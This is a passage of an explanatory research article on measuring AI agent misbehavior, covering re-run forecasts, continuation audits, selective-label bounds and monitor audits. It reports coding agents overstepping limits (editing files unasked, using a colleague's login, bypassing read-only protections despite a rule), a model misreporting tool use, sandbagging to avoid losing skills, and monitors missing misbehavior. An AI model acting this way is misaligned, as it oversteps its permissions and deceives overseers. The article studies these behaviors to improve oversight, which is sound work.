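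Simulation beat "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues explain that many rates barely moved between the two models, and that their simulation has a persistent bias that shows up most when there is little real change to detect. That seems right, but it helps little in practice because a developer doesn't know before release which rates will move.

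The worst estimate was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as if it had run a search. The behavior began with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that auditing simulated conversations would have revealed it before that release. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulated rate was 21 times too low, while assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

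### Where the forecasts went wrong

A forecast like this can be wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real one, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could tell these two causes apart by re-running it on its own conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's.

Environment fidelity error is the gap between GPT-5.4 re-run on its own conversations and GPT-5.4's actual rate. The model and the mix of conversations are the same, so the gap comes from the simulated setting. Prefix fidelity error is the gap between GPT-5.4 re-run on GPT-5.2's conversations and GPT-5.4 re-run on its own. Here the setting is the same and only the conversations differ. The two errors multiply to give the total:

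forecast / actual = (re-run on old prefixes / re-run on new prefixes) × (re-run on new prefixes / actual)

An overestimate from one source can therefore hide an underestimate from the other. In the worst misses, most of the error came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5. The calculator hacking estimate was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight (21 divided by 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected. Calculator hacking would plausibly be especially affected, since it depends on how the browser tool behaves.

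This is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the prefixes came from the model's immediate predecessor, used in the same product. When the researchers instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that the WildChat forecasts were worst where current use differed most from the old data, especially for technical and agentic misbehavior. A new model that attracts new uses could cause similar errors even if the prefixes were only a month old.

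The method can miss rare misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, the researchers calculated that they could reliably find a new kind of misbehavior only if it occurred in at least about 1 in 35,000 replies. This assumed their audit would catch anything that appeared ten times in some 700,000 conversations. The method also regenerates only one reply, so it can't show harm that builds up over several exchanges. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

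Agents are harder still to rerun, because one coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator the original tool results, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past calls and read-only network access. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and tried to pick the real one. Without these aids, it picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. Both models were based on GPT-5.4, though, and a result that looks realistic may still differ from what the real system would have returned.

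OpenAI now uses such simulations to compare models before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol across more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Comparing models this way is safer than forecasting a rate, because an environment error that affects both models equally cancels out of the ratio. However, an error may affect one model more than the other. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts, but warns that stripping personal details from the conversations may have caused more false alarms for one model than the other.

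### Continuing a real session

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's traffic, and most ordinary conversations never reach the situation they want to study. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) instead uses public records of 100 real sessions in which programmers worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model chooses a natural place to cut each session. From there, another model, the auditor, writes the user's messages and the tool results to steer the session toward a chosen situation, while the model under test plays the coding agent. Judges read the whole transcript but score only what comes after the cut.

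Lim and Neo tested Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three situations, making 900 audits:

| Situation | Overstep | Audits with the overstep, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | The agent edits files anyway | 6 to 31, depending on the model |
| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's is in a nearby file | The agent uses the colleague's login | 1 to 6 |
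| The agent needs to edit a read-only file | The agent gets around the protection | 87 to 94 |

The read-only result is ambiguous, since an agent might mistake the protection for a fault and try to repair it. Lim and Neo tested this by returning to the same 100 cut points and adding a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then never bypassed the protection, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 audits. Zero in 100 is consistent with a rate of up to about 3%, and 13 in 100 suggests one between 8% and 21%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In one of the 13, Kimi K3 described the rule as "a hard constraint from the project" and then reasoned that it had to work around it, so mistaking the protection for a fault can't explain that run.

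A human reviewer checked 30 audits without knowing the judge's verdict, which model was acting or whether the extra rule was present. In the two situations with a login or a read-only file, the reviewer agreed with the judge in all 18 cases that the reviewer could decide. In the question-only situation, they agreed in 7 of 10. In the other three, they disagreed about whether editing a comment or a document counted as editing a file. It did under the written definition, but the reviewer had assumed that only changes to the program mattered. Blinding doesn't help with this kind of disagreement, and a loose definition could have changed the reported rate considerably.

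To test realism, Lim and Neo had a judge compare each transcript with real ones and say which looked more real. The judge chose the continued sessions 42% of the time, the sessions they came from 43%, and audits with no real session behind them 29%. The 42% comes from 90 audits, but these came from only ten sessions, and 92% of the variation in their scores was between sessions. The audits therefore provide much less information than 90 separate sessions would. Lim and Neo calculated their intervals from the ten sessions.

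These audits can show what a model does once a session reaches a certain point, but not how often users would bring it there. Steering also sometimes fails. In some login audits, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login, so its good behavior there is no evidence of restraint. Because Claude wrote the first part of every session, the tested models were continuing another model's work, which may have affected their behavior.

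### Using re-runs to test motives

Singh and colleagues used re-runs to ask why a model had acted as it did. They gave Kimi K2.5 the job of improving an email that sought investment for a company in Myanmar. Among the company's documents was a legal review showing that its main client used the product to watch and target an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email. Its reasoning mentioned ethics, the law, the investors' interests and the company's own good, any of which could have been the real driver. The researchers changed one thing at a time:

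| Change to the documents or instructions | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Legal review contains nothing worrying | 0% |
| Product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| No mention that the workflow is automated | 51% |
| Review says investors face no risk | 54% |
| Review says the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Several of these motives removed together | about 3% |

Ethical concern had the largest effect, but about a third of runs still contained a warning without it, so it can't be the only cause. The researchers then kept the documents the same and changed who would receive the email. The model warned the company's board in 88% of runs, investors in 65% and a possible buyer of the company in 56%. It warned a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and the company's landlords in 11%. If the warnings were mainly meant to hold the company to account, the reporter and the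 regulator should have been among those warned most often. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model was protecting people with money at stake.

That explanation fits the numbers, but changing the recipient changes more than the financial stake. A board, unlike a reporter, is entitled to see an internal legal review. A model that protected confidentiality might produce part of the same ranking, although it would probably warn outside investors less often. Testing a recipient who has authority inside the company but no money in it would help separate the two explanations.

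Changing one thing at a time can also miss a real cause. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only from 65% to 59%, a difference small enough to be chance. After the researchers removed several other motives, including signs that the email was misleading, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%. The country did matter, but changing it made little difference while the model had other reasons to warn. So even if the model would have done the same without X, X may still have played a part.

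The model's stated reasons implied a different ranking. When it had to explain its edits, it cited investor protection in every warning and ethics in 84% of them, though removing the ethical content had a much larger effect.

In another of their cases, changing the prompt showed that apparent self-preservation was mostly a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a score above 50% would lead its developers to remove its skills instead of deploying it. Its reasoning showed confusion about whether the user wanted a low score, and when the researchers made clear that the user did not, the rate of deliberate failure fell from 60.5% to 4.2%. Singh and colleagues warn that such edits rarely work as intended the first time. They read the new transcripts after each edit to see how the model had interpreted it.

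### What defeats a re-run

The environment that the agent's tools act on may have changed since the original run. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes "live" replay, which calls the real systems again, from "mock" replay, which feeds the agent the recorded results. Live replay has failed if an identical call returns a different result, such as "file not found" because the original run deleted the file. Mock replay fails when the agent makes a call that the original agent never made, since the log has no result for it. Investigators should report how often this happens, because the rest of the run then depends on invented results.

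People would also have replied differently. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that a developer's recorded messages may no longer fit once the agent takes another path. The mismatch is easy to spot when a user approves "the second option" and the agent has offered none. A common remedy is to have a language model play the user, but errors are then harder to spot because the conversation reads smoothly. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which replays recorded coding sessions this way, the simulated user asks only for what the real user asked for, even if the new path would have prompted other requests. It also reads every tool result, while a real user might skim, so it could stop a mistake that a real user would have missed.

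Some of the original context may be missing. If there are many original runs, re-running the same model with nothing changed can suggest this by giving a different rate, as happened with GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A single incident has no original rate to compare with, so the investigator can only look for direct clues, such as a mention in the agent's reasoning of a document that the restored context doesn't contain.

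Finally, the weights may have changed while the model's name stayed the same. The sign is that identical prompts give rates that differ between dates by more than sampling error allows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first released. Lim and Neo accessed two of their three models through a service that spreads requests over several hosts, and did not fix which host answered. Developers can guard against this by logging the exact version and re-running a fixed set of prompts at intervals. If the version that deleted the file is no longer available, re-running its successor only shows what the successor would do.

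## What the allowed cases say about the blocked ones

When nobody can re-run a blocked command, the investigator has to reason from the log. In the invented log of 10,000 requests, reviewers blocked 2,000, and 160 of the 8,000 they allowed (2%) did harm. The manager assumed that the harm rate for all 10,000 requests was also 2%.

Taking each request as it stood, the true rate is a weighted average:

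overall rate = (allowed share × allowed rate) + (blocked share × blocked rate)

For this log, that is 0.8 × 2% plus 0.2 × an unknown rate. The manager in effect used 2% for the unknown rate too. Subtracting the manager's figure from the true one gives the error:

error = blocked share × (blocked rate − allowed rate)

If 12% of the blocked requests would have done harm, the true overall rate is 4%, and the manager's figure is 2 percentage points too low. If none of them would have, the true rate is 1.6%, and the figure is 0.4 percentage points too high.

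Strict reviewers block a larger share of requests, and skilled reviewers widen the gap between the two rates. The allowed requests therefore tend to be the worst guide to the blocked ones where reviewers do the most good.

### Bounds, and what narrows them

The rate among blocked cases must be between 0% and 100%, so the overall rate is between 1.6% and 21.6%. Economists call these worst-case bounds. The gap between them always equals the share of cases that were blocked, here 20 percentage points.

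The upper bound requires every blocked request to be harmful, which is hard to believe of an agent whose allowed requests were harmless 98% of the time. If blocked requests were one to five times as likely to do harm as allowed ones, their harm rate would be between 2% and 10%, and the overall rate would be between 2.0% and 3.6%.

| Assumed harm rate of blocked requests, relative to allowed ones | Harmful requests among the 2,000 blocked | Overall rate |
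|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 0 to 2,000 | 1.6% to 21.6% |
| At least as high | 40 to 2,000 | 2.0% to 21.6% |
| 1 to 10 times as high | 40 to 400 | 2.0% to 5.6% |
| 1 to 5 times as high | 40 to 200 | 2.0% to 3.6% |
| The same | 40 | 2.0% |

Every row uses the same log, so no row adds information about the blocked requests. The range shrinks from 20 percentage points to 1.6 only because the assumption changes. Anyone who reports "2.0% to 3.6%" should also report the "one to five times" assumption behind it and the reason for choosing five.

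The middle column covers the narrower question of how many blocked requests would have done harm. Without an assumption, the log is consistent with any answer from none to all of them.

### Why a longer or more detailed log may not help

If we treat the log as a sample of the agent's behavior, the 2% has a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%. Ten times as many requests would narrow the interval to about 1.9% to 2.1%. But the worst-case bounds would still be 20 percentage points apart if the reviewers kept blocking a fifth of the requests.

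More data can even entrench a mistake when developers retrain a decision-making program on the outcomes it allowed. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) simulates such a system, with initial training data that left out the favorable cases from a group making up 15% of the population. The system rejected everyone in that group, so it never collected an outcome that could correct it, and retraining changed nothing. Its accuracy on the data it collected did not reveal the problem. An automatic blocker for agent commands could fail in the same way.

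A more obvious remedy is to compare blocked requests with allowed ones of the same recorded kind. Suppose the log shows which commands delete files:

| | Allowed | Harmful among allowed | Blocked | Expected harmful among blocked, at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 1,000 | 90 (9%) | 1,500 | 135 |
| Other commands | 7,000 | 70 (1%) | 500 | 5 |
| Total | 8,000 | 160 (2%) | 2,000 | 140 |

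The estimate for all 10,000 requests rises from 2% to 3% because the reviewers blocked mostly deletions, and deletions are riskier. If their decisions had depended only on the type of command and chance, 3% would be a sound estimate.

But suppose the reviewers also knew which folders fed the live payment system, and allowed a deletion only when they knew the folder was unimportant. The blocked deletions might then have done harm 40% of the time instead of 9%, even though the log would be exactly the same. That would mean 600 harmful deletions instead of 135, and an overall harm rate of about 7.7%.

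Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, call such knowledge "soft information". Their examples include interviews, free text and unlogged history. A human reviewer who has read the whole conversation or asked a colleague probably has some of this information.

When a program reviews the commands, there is no confounding if the log holds everything the program read, because no unrecorded factor can have affected its decision. But a program with a fixed rule always makes the same decision on the same input, so overlap fails, and the log has no outcomes for the kinds of request the program blocks.

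### Putting a limit on confounding

Between assuming no confounding and assuming nothing, there is room for a stated limit. Rambachan and colleagues define, for cases with recorded features x,

δ(x) = rate among refused cases with features x − rate among accepted cases with features x

Applying the error formula within each kind of case gives an overall rate equal to the accepted rate plus the refused share times δ(x). The researcher states the lowest and highest values δ(x) could take, and these set the bounds on the overall rate. Setting both values to zero assumes no confounding, while allowing every possible value of δ(x) gives the worst-case bounds. Extending this method to an agent's log rests on argument and again requires treating each request as fixed.

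The limit can be set with a multiplier, such as "one to five times as likely". In this framework, the multiplier compares refused cases with accepted ones that have the same recorded features. A multiplier is incomplete without specifying which requests are compared, and the choice makes a large difference in the agent log. If blocked deletions were one to five times as likely to do harm as allowed deletions, and likewise for other commands, 140 to 700 of the blocked requests would be harmful. The overall rate would be 3.0% to 8.6%, whereas the same multiplier applied to the whole log gave 2.0% to 3.6%.

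Sometimes the records contain a proxy outcome for every case, including the refused ones. For example, a lender may be able to see whether a refused applicant defaulted on a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues derive bounds by assuming that the proxy matches the true outcome equally often in refused and accepted cases. For an agent, the proxy could be a classifier that reads every command and predicts whether it would do harm. Suppose the classifier was right about 95% of the allowed commands and predicts harm for 10% of the blocked ones. If it is also wrong about 5% of the blocked commands, their true harm rate is 5% if all the mistakes are false alarms and 15% if they are all misses. The harm rate across all commands is then between 2.6% and 4.6%.

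Assuming equal accuracy makes it easy to get a narrow range, but the assumption can be very misleading. A classifier that calls every command harmless is correct on 98% of the allowed commands. If we assume that it is also correct on 98% of the blocked ones, then exactly 2% of those are harmful, which is the manager's answer again. When harm is rare among allowed commands, a classifier can be accurate on them even if it can't recognize dangerous ones.

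Any particular limit on confounding is often hard to defend. An alternative is to start from a conclusion and work out how much confounding it can withstand, which is its breakdown point. Suppose the manager wants to claim that fewer than 5% of the agent's requests would have done harm. If the manager compares blocked requests with allowed ones overall, the claim holds until blocked requests are 8.5 times as likely to do harm. If the manager compares requests of the same kind, the claim fails at about 2.4 times. The manager then has to argue that reviewers' unrecorded knowledge accounts for less than a 2.4-fold difference in risk, which people who know the reviewers can at least discuss.

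Bounds can also guide decisions about new cases. Rambachan and colleagues consider a decision maker who wants the best result in the worst case. The optimal rule is to accept a case if a weighted average of its upper and lower risk bounds falls below a threshold, with the weights and threshold set according to how bad each kind of mistake is.

### The Australian loans

Rambachan and colleagues tried their method on 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia from July 2017 to July 2019. About a third ended in a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The other applications have no outcome, either because the bank refused or because the applicant turned down its offer. An applicant might turn down an offer because a competitor had made a better one, which the bank's records wouldn't show.

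Because two-thirds of the outcomes are missing, the records narrow the range of possible rates much less than the agent log does. Putting the round figures into the weighted average gives a default rate for all applicants between 0.7% and 67%. If unfunded applicants were one to two times as likely to default as funded ones, the overall rate would be 2.0% to 3.3%.

The researchers were mainly interested in how well a credit score predicts default. They built a benchmark score from funded loans and assumed that unfunded applications were at least as risky as funded ones with the same recorded details. They then varied how much riskier the unfunded ones could be:

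| Highest assumed multiplier | Measure of the score's performance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | Mean square error | 0.143 |
| 2 | Mean square error | 0.138 to 0.182 |
| 1 (no confounding) | AUC | 0.637 |
| 1.5 | AUC | 0.575 to 0.705 |

AUC is the chance that the score rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even a seemingly modest multiplier of 1.5 leaves open whether the score is moderately useful or only slightly better than guessing.

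The assumption also affects who would get a loan. Rambachan and colleagues built another score that allowed for unfunded applicants being up to twice as risky. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, switching from the benchmark to this score would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

The reported breakdown point is for the difference in error between income groups. Without confounding, the benchmark's mean square error was 0.169 for applications below the median income and 0.136 for those above it, a difference of about 24%. The bounds for the two groups don't overlap until the multiplier reaches 1.69, when the highest possible error for the higher-income group meets the lowest possible error for the lower-income group. For the difference to vanish at 1.69, confounding would therefore have to be strong among higher earners and roughly absent among lower earners.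 If it were equally strong in both groups, a multiplier of 1.69 would not be enough to explain away the difference.

The choice of measure matters too. Before allowing for any confounding, AUC was nearly the same for the two groups, at 0.616 for the lower-income group and 0.603 for the higher-income group. A breakdown point describes only one conclusion on one measure, so it doesn't show that the data are reliable in general.

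### Comparing two rules despite the missing outcomes

Some conclusions hold whatever the missing outcomes were. Suppose a company has an automatic rule for predicting which requests are harmful, and wants to know whether a new rule would make fewer mistakes on the 10,000 logged requests. It can run both rules on all of them. Wherever the rules agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the comparison depends only on the requests where they disagree.

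Suppose the old and new rules disagree on 300 allowed requests and 50 blocked ones. On the 300 with known outcomes, the new rule is right 200 times and the old rule 100 times. Even if the old rule is right about all 50 blocked requests, the new rule would be right more often, by 200 to 150. The company can be sure that the new rule makes fewer mistakes on this log, although each rule's own error rate remains uncertain by 20 points.

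Liu and colleagues prove a much more general version of this for decisions about people in two groups. The question comes partly from US employment law, under which a selection procedure can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer equally well with less discriminatory impact. They count one rule as better than another if it is at least as accurate for both groups, does not widen the gap between the groups' rates of favorable decisions, and improves on at least one of these measures. The gap can be calculated from the decisions alone, but accuracy depends on the missing outcomes.

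They show that the existing rule is hardest to beat when every missing outcome matches its decision. If some rule beats it even then, they can construct a single rule that is more accurate for both groups, without widening the gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. If no rule does, the records leave open the possibility that the existing one is already as good as possible.

The result covers only yes-or-no outcomes and that particular measure of fairness. It also requires some observed outcomes of both sorts for every kind of case, so it could not handle a log in which reviewers blocked every deletion of a production database. The October 2026 draft does not apply the result to real data. Still, it suggests investigators should ask whether a comparison is enough for their purpose before working to defend a multiplier.

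### Patients nobody tested

Medical records often give untested patients a label, which hides the gap. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and several of its definitions depend on a blood culture. Under those definitions, a patient whose doctor never ordered one counts as negative, as Chang and Wiens (2024) point out in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*. This is the formula Y = D × Y\* again, with D as the decision to test.

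A model trained on such labels partly learns whom doctors test instead of who is ill. Chang and Wiens use the term "disparate censorship" for cases where testing also differs between groups. Doctors test women for cardiovascular disease less often than they should, so a model trained on their records may recommend fewer tests for women. The new records would then make women look even healthier.

Chang and Wiens simulated this so they would know every patient's true condition. In one setting, doctors tested a quarter of the patients and were twice as likely to test people from the group with half the rate of illness. Chang and Wiens repeated the simulation with many different relationships between symptoms and illness. Models that counted untested patients as healthy had a median AUC of 0.657, while models trained only on tested patients had a median of 0.815. Chang and Wiens's own method,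 which estimates the missing labels and accounts for how likely each patient was to be tested, had a lower median of 0.787, but its worst result was 0.768, compared with 0.623 for training only on tested patients.

The good median for tested patients depends on the simulation having no confounding. Among simulated patients with the same recorded features, those who were tested were no more or less likely to be ill than those who weren't. Real doctors may decide whom to test partly from a patient's pain or how sick the patient looks, which they don't always record.

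Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, allowed for such unrecorded signs in a study of breast cancer. They used British data on 54,746 women aged 45 or under, of whom 51% had a mammogram in the next ten years. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 3% of the tested women. Only 0.05% of the untested women had a recorded diagnosis, but cancer is rarely found without a test.

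The researchers had a figure that the agent's manager lacks, a rate for the whole population. National statistics suggested that about 2% of all these women would develop breast cancer. We can put that into the weighted average and solve for the missing rate:

2% = (0.51 × 3%) + (0.49 × untested rate)

The estimated rate among untested women is about 1%, which is a third of the rate among tested women but about twenty times the rate in the records. Assuming that untested women are either like the tested women or healthy would therefore misstate their risk.

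Without the 2% figure, the model inferred that the risk of breast cancer rises and then falls as women approach 45, which contradicts the medical evidence. The tested women showed the same misleading pattern. Britain invites women for routine screening from age 50, so younger women who have mammograms often have a particular reason. Adding the 2% figure produced a more plausible trend. Balachandar and colleagues also tried several simpler models, including some that counted untested women as healthy, but each either learned an implausible age trend or predicted worse.

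The model's risk estimates held up reasonably well where they could be checked, among untested women who came back for a later visit. By then, 4.1% of the fifth of these women with the highest estimated risk had developed cancer, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest.

A company would make the sepsis mistake if it recorded "no incident" for every blocked command in an agent's log and trained a risk classifier on the result. The classifier would then rate the commands reviewers most wanted to stop as the safest. The company could use the breast cancer remedy if the same agent had once done similar work without reviewers. If 3% of all requests in that period were harmful, that would imply that 7% of the blocked requests were harmful, assuming the agent makes much the same requests with or without reviewers.

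### The misses that a monitor's alerts cannot show

Developers also use monitors, models that read other models' transcripts and flag suspicious ones. If people review only the flagged transcripts, the apparently safe cases are now the ones with no known outcome. Reviewers can still measure the share of alerts that were justified, but not the share of bad transcripts that the monitor missed, because they will find zero misses however bad the monitor is.

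Researchers who study medical tests call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. A biopsy settles whether they have it, but most patients with a normal scan never get one:

| Scan | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
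|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The last column scales up each row to include patients without a biopsy, assuming they were like those who had one and got the same scan result. On that assumption, the scan caught 67 of about 117 cancers, or 57%, and missed 43% instead of 9%. The bias works the other way for healthy patients, and the correction raises the share correctly cleared from 58% to 91%.

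*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* reviews research on thyroid nodules and reports that it was the most frequent source of bias in the studies covered. Doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only for nodules that surgeons remove, so AI models trained and tested on those cases probably look better than they would in ordinary practice.

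The correction is simple, but its result depends heavily on the few misses that happen to be found. In the example, finding 5 cancers among the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans gives a corrected catch rate of 57%. Finding 2 gives 77%, 1 gives 87% and none gives 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a study that reported a corrected catch rate of 100% for a cervical cancer test. The study had found no misses, and they calculate that a single one would have lowered the rate to 70%.

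A large study can still give imprecise estimates if few patients get the definitive test. In simulations of 5,000 patients, with about 10% getting that test, the true AUC was 0.750, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860. That is about as imprecise as a study of 100 patients who all get the test.

Monitors for AI agents are probably in a harder position, because they flag a much smaller share of cases. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes a system that monitors OpenAI's internal coding agents. In about five months, it scanned tens of millions of sessions and sent about 1,000 to human reviewers as moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. No session received the highest severity rating. IT Brief UK reports that people see only the sessions that look problematic, and that OpenAI acknowledged it could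 not yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses something in real traffic.

A monitor's alerts alone can't show what share of misbehavior it catches, because that share also depends on how much it misses. Suppose a monitor reads 10 million sessions and flags 1,000, and reviewers confirm real misbehavior in 500 of those. If 1 in 10,000 of the unflagged sessions also contains misbehavior, the monitor has missed about 1,000 cases and caught only a third of the total. If the rate is 1 in a million, it has missed about 10 and caught 98%.

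To find out what a monitor misses, people have to read some of the sessions it didn't flag. A lack of later complaints doesn't show that those sessions were clean. Medical studies sometimes rely on a similar check. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive test for a blood clot. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. Using a weaker check for negative results than for positive ones can make a test look better than it is. The problem may be worse for monitors, because a lung clot tends to cause symptoms, while an agent's misbehavior may leave nothing for anyone to complain about.

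## Narrowing the bounds with audits and differences between reviewers

A company can audit a monitor by reading a random sample of the sessions it didn't flag. The company in the invented log can audit its 2,000 blocked requests in the same way. It draws 100 of them at random, restores the state each one would have acted on, runs the command in a sandbox and records the result.

Suppose 12 of the 100 end in a harmful change. The estimated harm rate for blocked requests is then 12%, and the overall rate is

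(0.8 × 2%) + (0.2 × 12%) = 4.0%

With 12 harmful results in 100, the 95% interval for the harm rate among blocked cases is about 7% to 20%, so the overall rate is between roughly 3.0% and 5.6%. From the log alone, we could only say it was between 1.6% and 21.6%.

The audit also tests the multipliers from the previous section. Blocked requests appear to be six times as likely to do harm as allowed ones, with a range of about 3.5 to 10 times, so the manager's assumption that the two rates are equal is wrong. The assumption that blocked requests are at most five times as risky could still be true, because a blocked rate of 10% is well inside the interval. The manager's claim that fewer than 5% of all requests would have done harm is also unsettled. If the company audited 400 requests and again found 12% harmful, the overall range would shrink to between 3.4% and 4.7%, which would settle that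 claim.

An audit is the strongest source of extra information because it requires no assumptions about the reviewers. Liu and colleagues get exact answers only by assuming overlap and no confounding. A random draw from all the blocked requests satisfies both assumptions by design. The reviewers may have known things that aren't in the log, but that knowledge doesn't affect which blocked requests the company draws.

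### Spreading the audit across kinds of request

The company can sample some kinds of request more heavily than others, as long as it knows each request's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Suppose it audits 50 of the 1,500 blocked deletions and 50 of the 500 other blocked commands. Each audited deletion then represents 30 requests, and each of the other audited commands represents 10. If 8 of the audited deletions and 1 of the other audited commands do harm, the estimate is 8 × 30 + 1 × 10 = 250 harmful requests among the 2,000. Without the weights, 9 harmful requests in a sample of 100 would give an estimate of 180.

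For a fixed number of audits, the estimate is most precise when the number given to each kind is proportional to its size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is its harm rate. If the rates were 15% for deletions and 3% for the rest, 86 of 100 audits should go to deletions. The company doesn't know the rates in advance, so it needs a small pilot to estimate them. In this log, the split would reduce the standard error of the blocked rate only slightly, from about 3.2 percentage points to 3.1.

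Splitting matters much more when failures are rare, as with the monitor that flags 1,000 of 10 million sessions. Suppose it misses another 1,000 cases of misbehavior. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged sessions would have about a 90% chance of containing none of them. But the monitor gives each session a score, and perhaps 800 of the missed cases are among the 100,000 unflagged sessions that came closest to an alert. Reading a random 1,000 of those would turn up about eight missed cases.

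The other 9.9 million sessions contribute nearly all the uncertainty because there are so many of them, even though they look the safest. If people read 1,000 of them and find nothing, the true rate there could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean almost 30,000 missed cases.

In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) encountered this problem with job advertisements. A language model marked which of 35,618 postings offered remote work. Its false-positive rate was below 1%, so checking only the marked postings would have made it look very accurate, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. To measure those misses, people had to read unmarked postings too, and in the largest group one reviewed posting could represent 300. In the monitor example, one reviewed session would represent 9,900.

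Farahat also recommends hiding the outcome from the readers. When readers could see the salary, their decisions about which jobs were remote tracked pay about three times as steeply as when they couldn't, though the evidence for a real difference was only suggestive. The equivalent for the agent log is to mix in some allowed requests, so that the people grading the sandbox results don't know which requests a reviewer had blocked.

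### Sandbox errors and commands too dangerous to run

The log contains the real outcomes of those allowed requests, so the company can also check whether the sandbox reproduces them. If the sandbox reproduces only half of the harmful changes, an audit result of 12% may reflect a true rate nearer 24%, and the overall rate would be 6.4% instead of 4.0%.

This correction assumes that the sandbox works as well for blocked requests as for allowed ones. This assumption is doubtful if reviewers blocked commands for touching outside systems that the sandbox lacks, such as a payment service. If the agent keeps working after the command runs, it may also recognize the sandbox and behave differently.

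Some commands may be too dangerous to run even in a sandbox. The company can report these separately, but it shouldn't quietly replace them with safer ones, because the audit would then describe only the requests the company was willing to run. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 blocked requests are too dangerous to run, and an audit of 100 of the other 1,800 finds 12 harmful. Then about 216 of the 1,800 are harmful, as are anywhere from 0 to 200 of the unrun requests, so the overall rate is between 3.8% and 5.8%. With sampling error, the range is 2.9% to 7.2%.

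Experts could narrow the bounds by judging the 200 cases from their text, but the answer would then depend on the experts. A dry run, which lists the files a command would delete without deleting them, provides firmer evidence, although it can't show the effects of losing those files.

Lenders have no sandbox, so they can learn whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. In *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, Wei (2021) studies how to balance the losses from accepting cases to learn their outcomes against the later value of that information. In the simplest case, which ignores differences between applicants, the best policy accepts cases above a threshold and makes the threshold stricter as outcomes accumulate. Early acceptances are worth more because what they reveal applies to more future decisions. A company could do the same with real agent requests, but only where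 it could tolerate the worst result.

### What different reviewers reveal

The log may already contain a useful experiment if several people did the reviewing. Suppose ten reviewers handled 1,000 requests each, and a random draw decided who received which request. Apart from chance, they all saw the same mix, so the share of requests that would do harm if allowed is the same for each of them. Here are three of the ten:

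| Reviewer | Requests allowed, of 1,000 | Harmful among allowed | Bounds on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 28 | 2.8% to 7.8% |
| B | 900 | 35 | 3.5% to 13.5% |
| C | 750 | 8 | 0.8% to 25.8% |

The last column gives the worst-case bounds from each reviewer's requests alone. A's are the narrowest because A blocked only 50 requests. The same overall rate must fall within every reviewer's bounds, so B's bounds raise the lower end from 2.8% to 3.5%.

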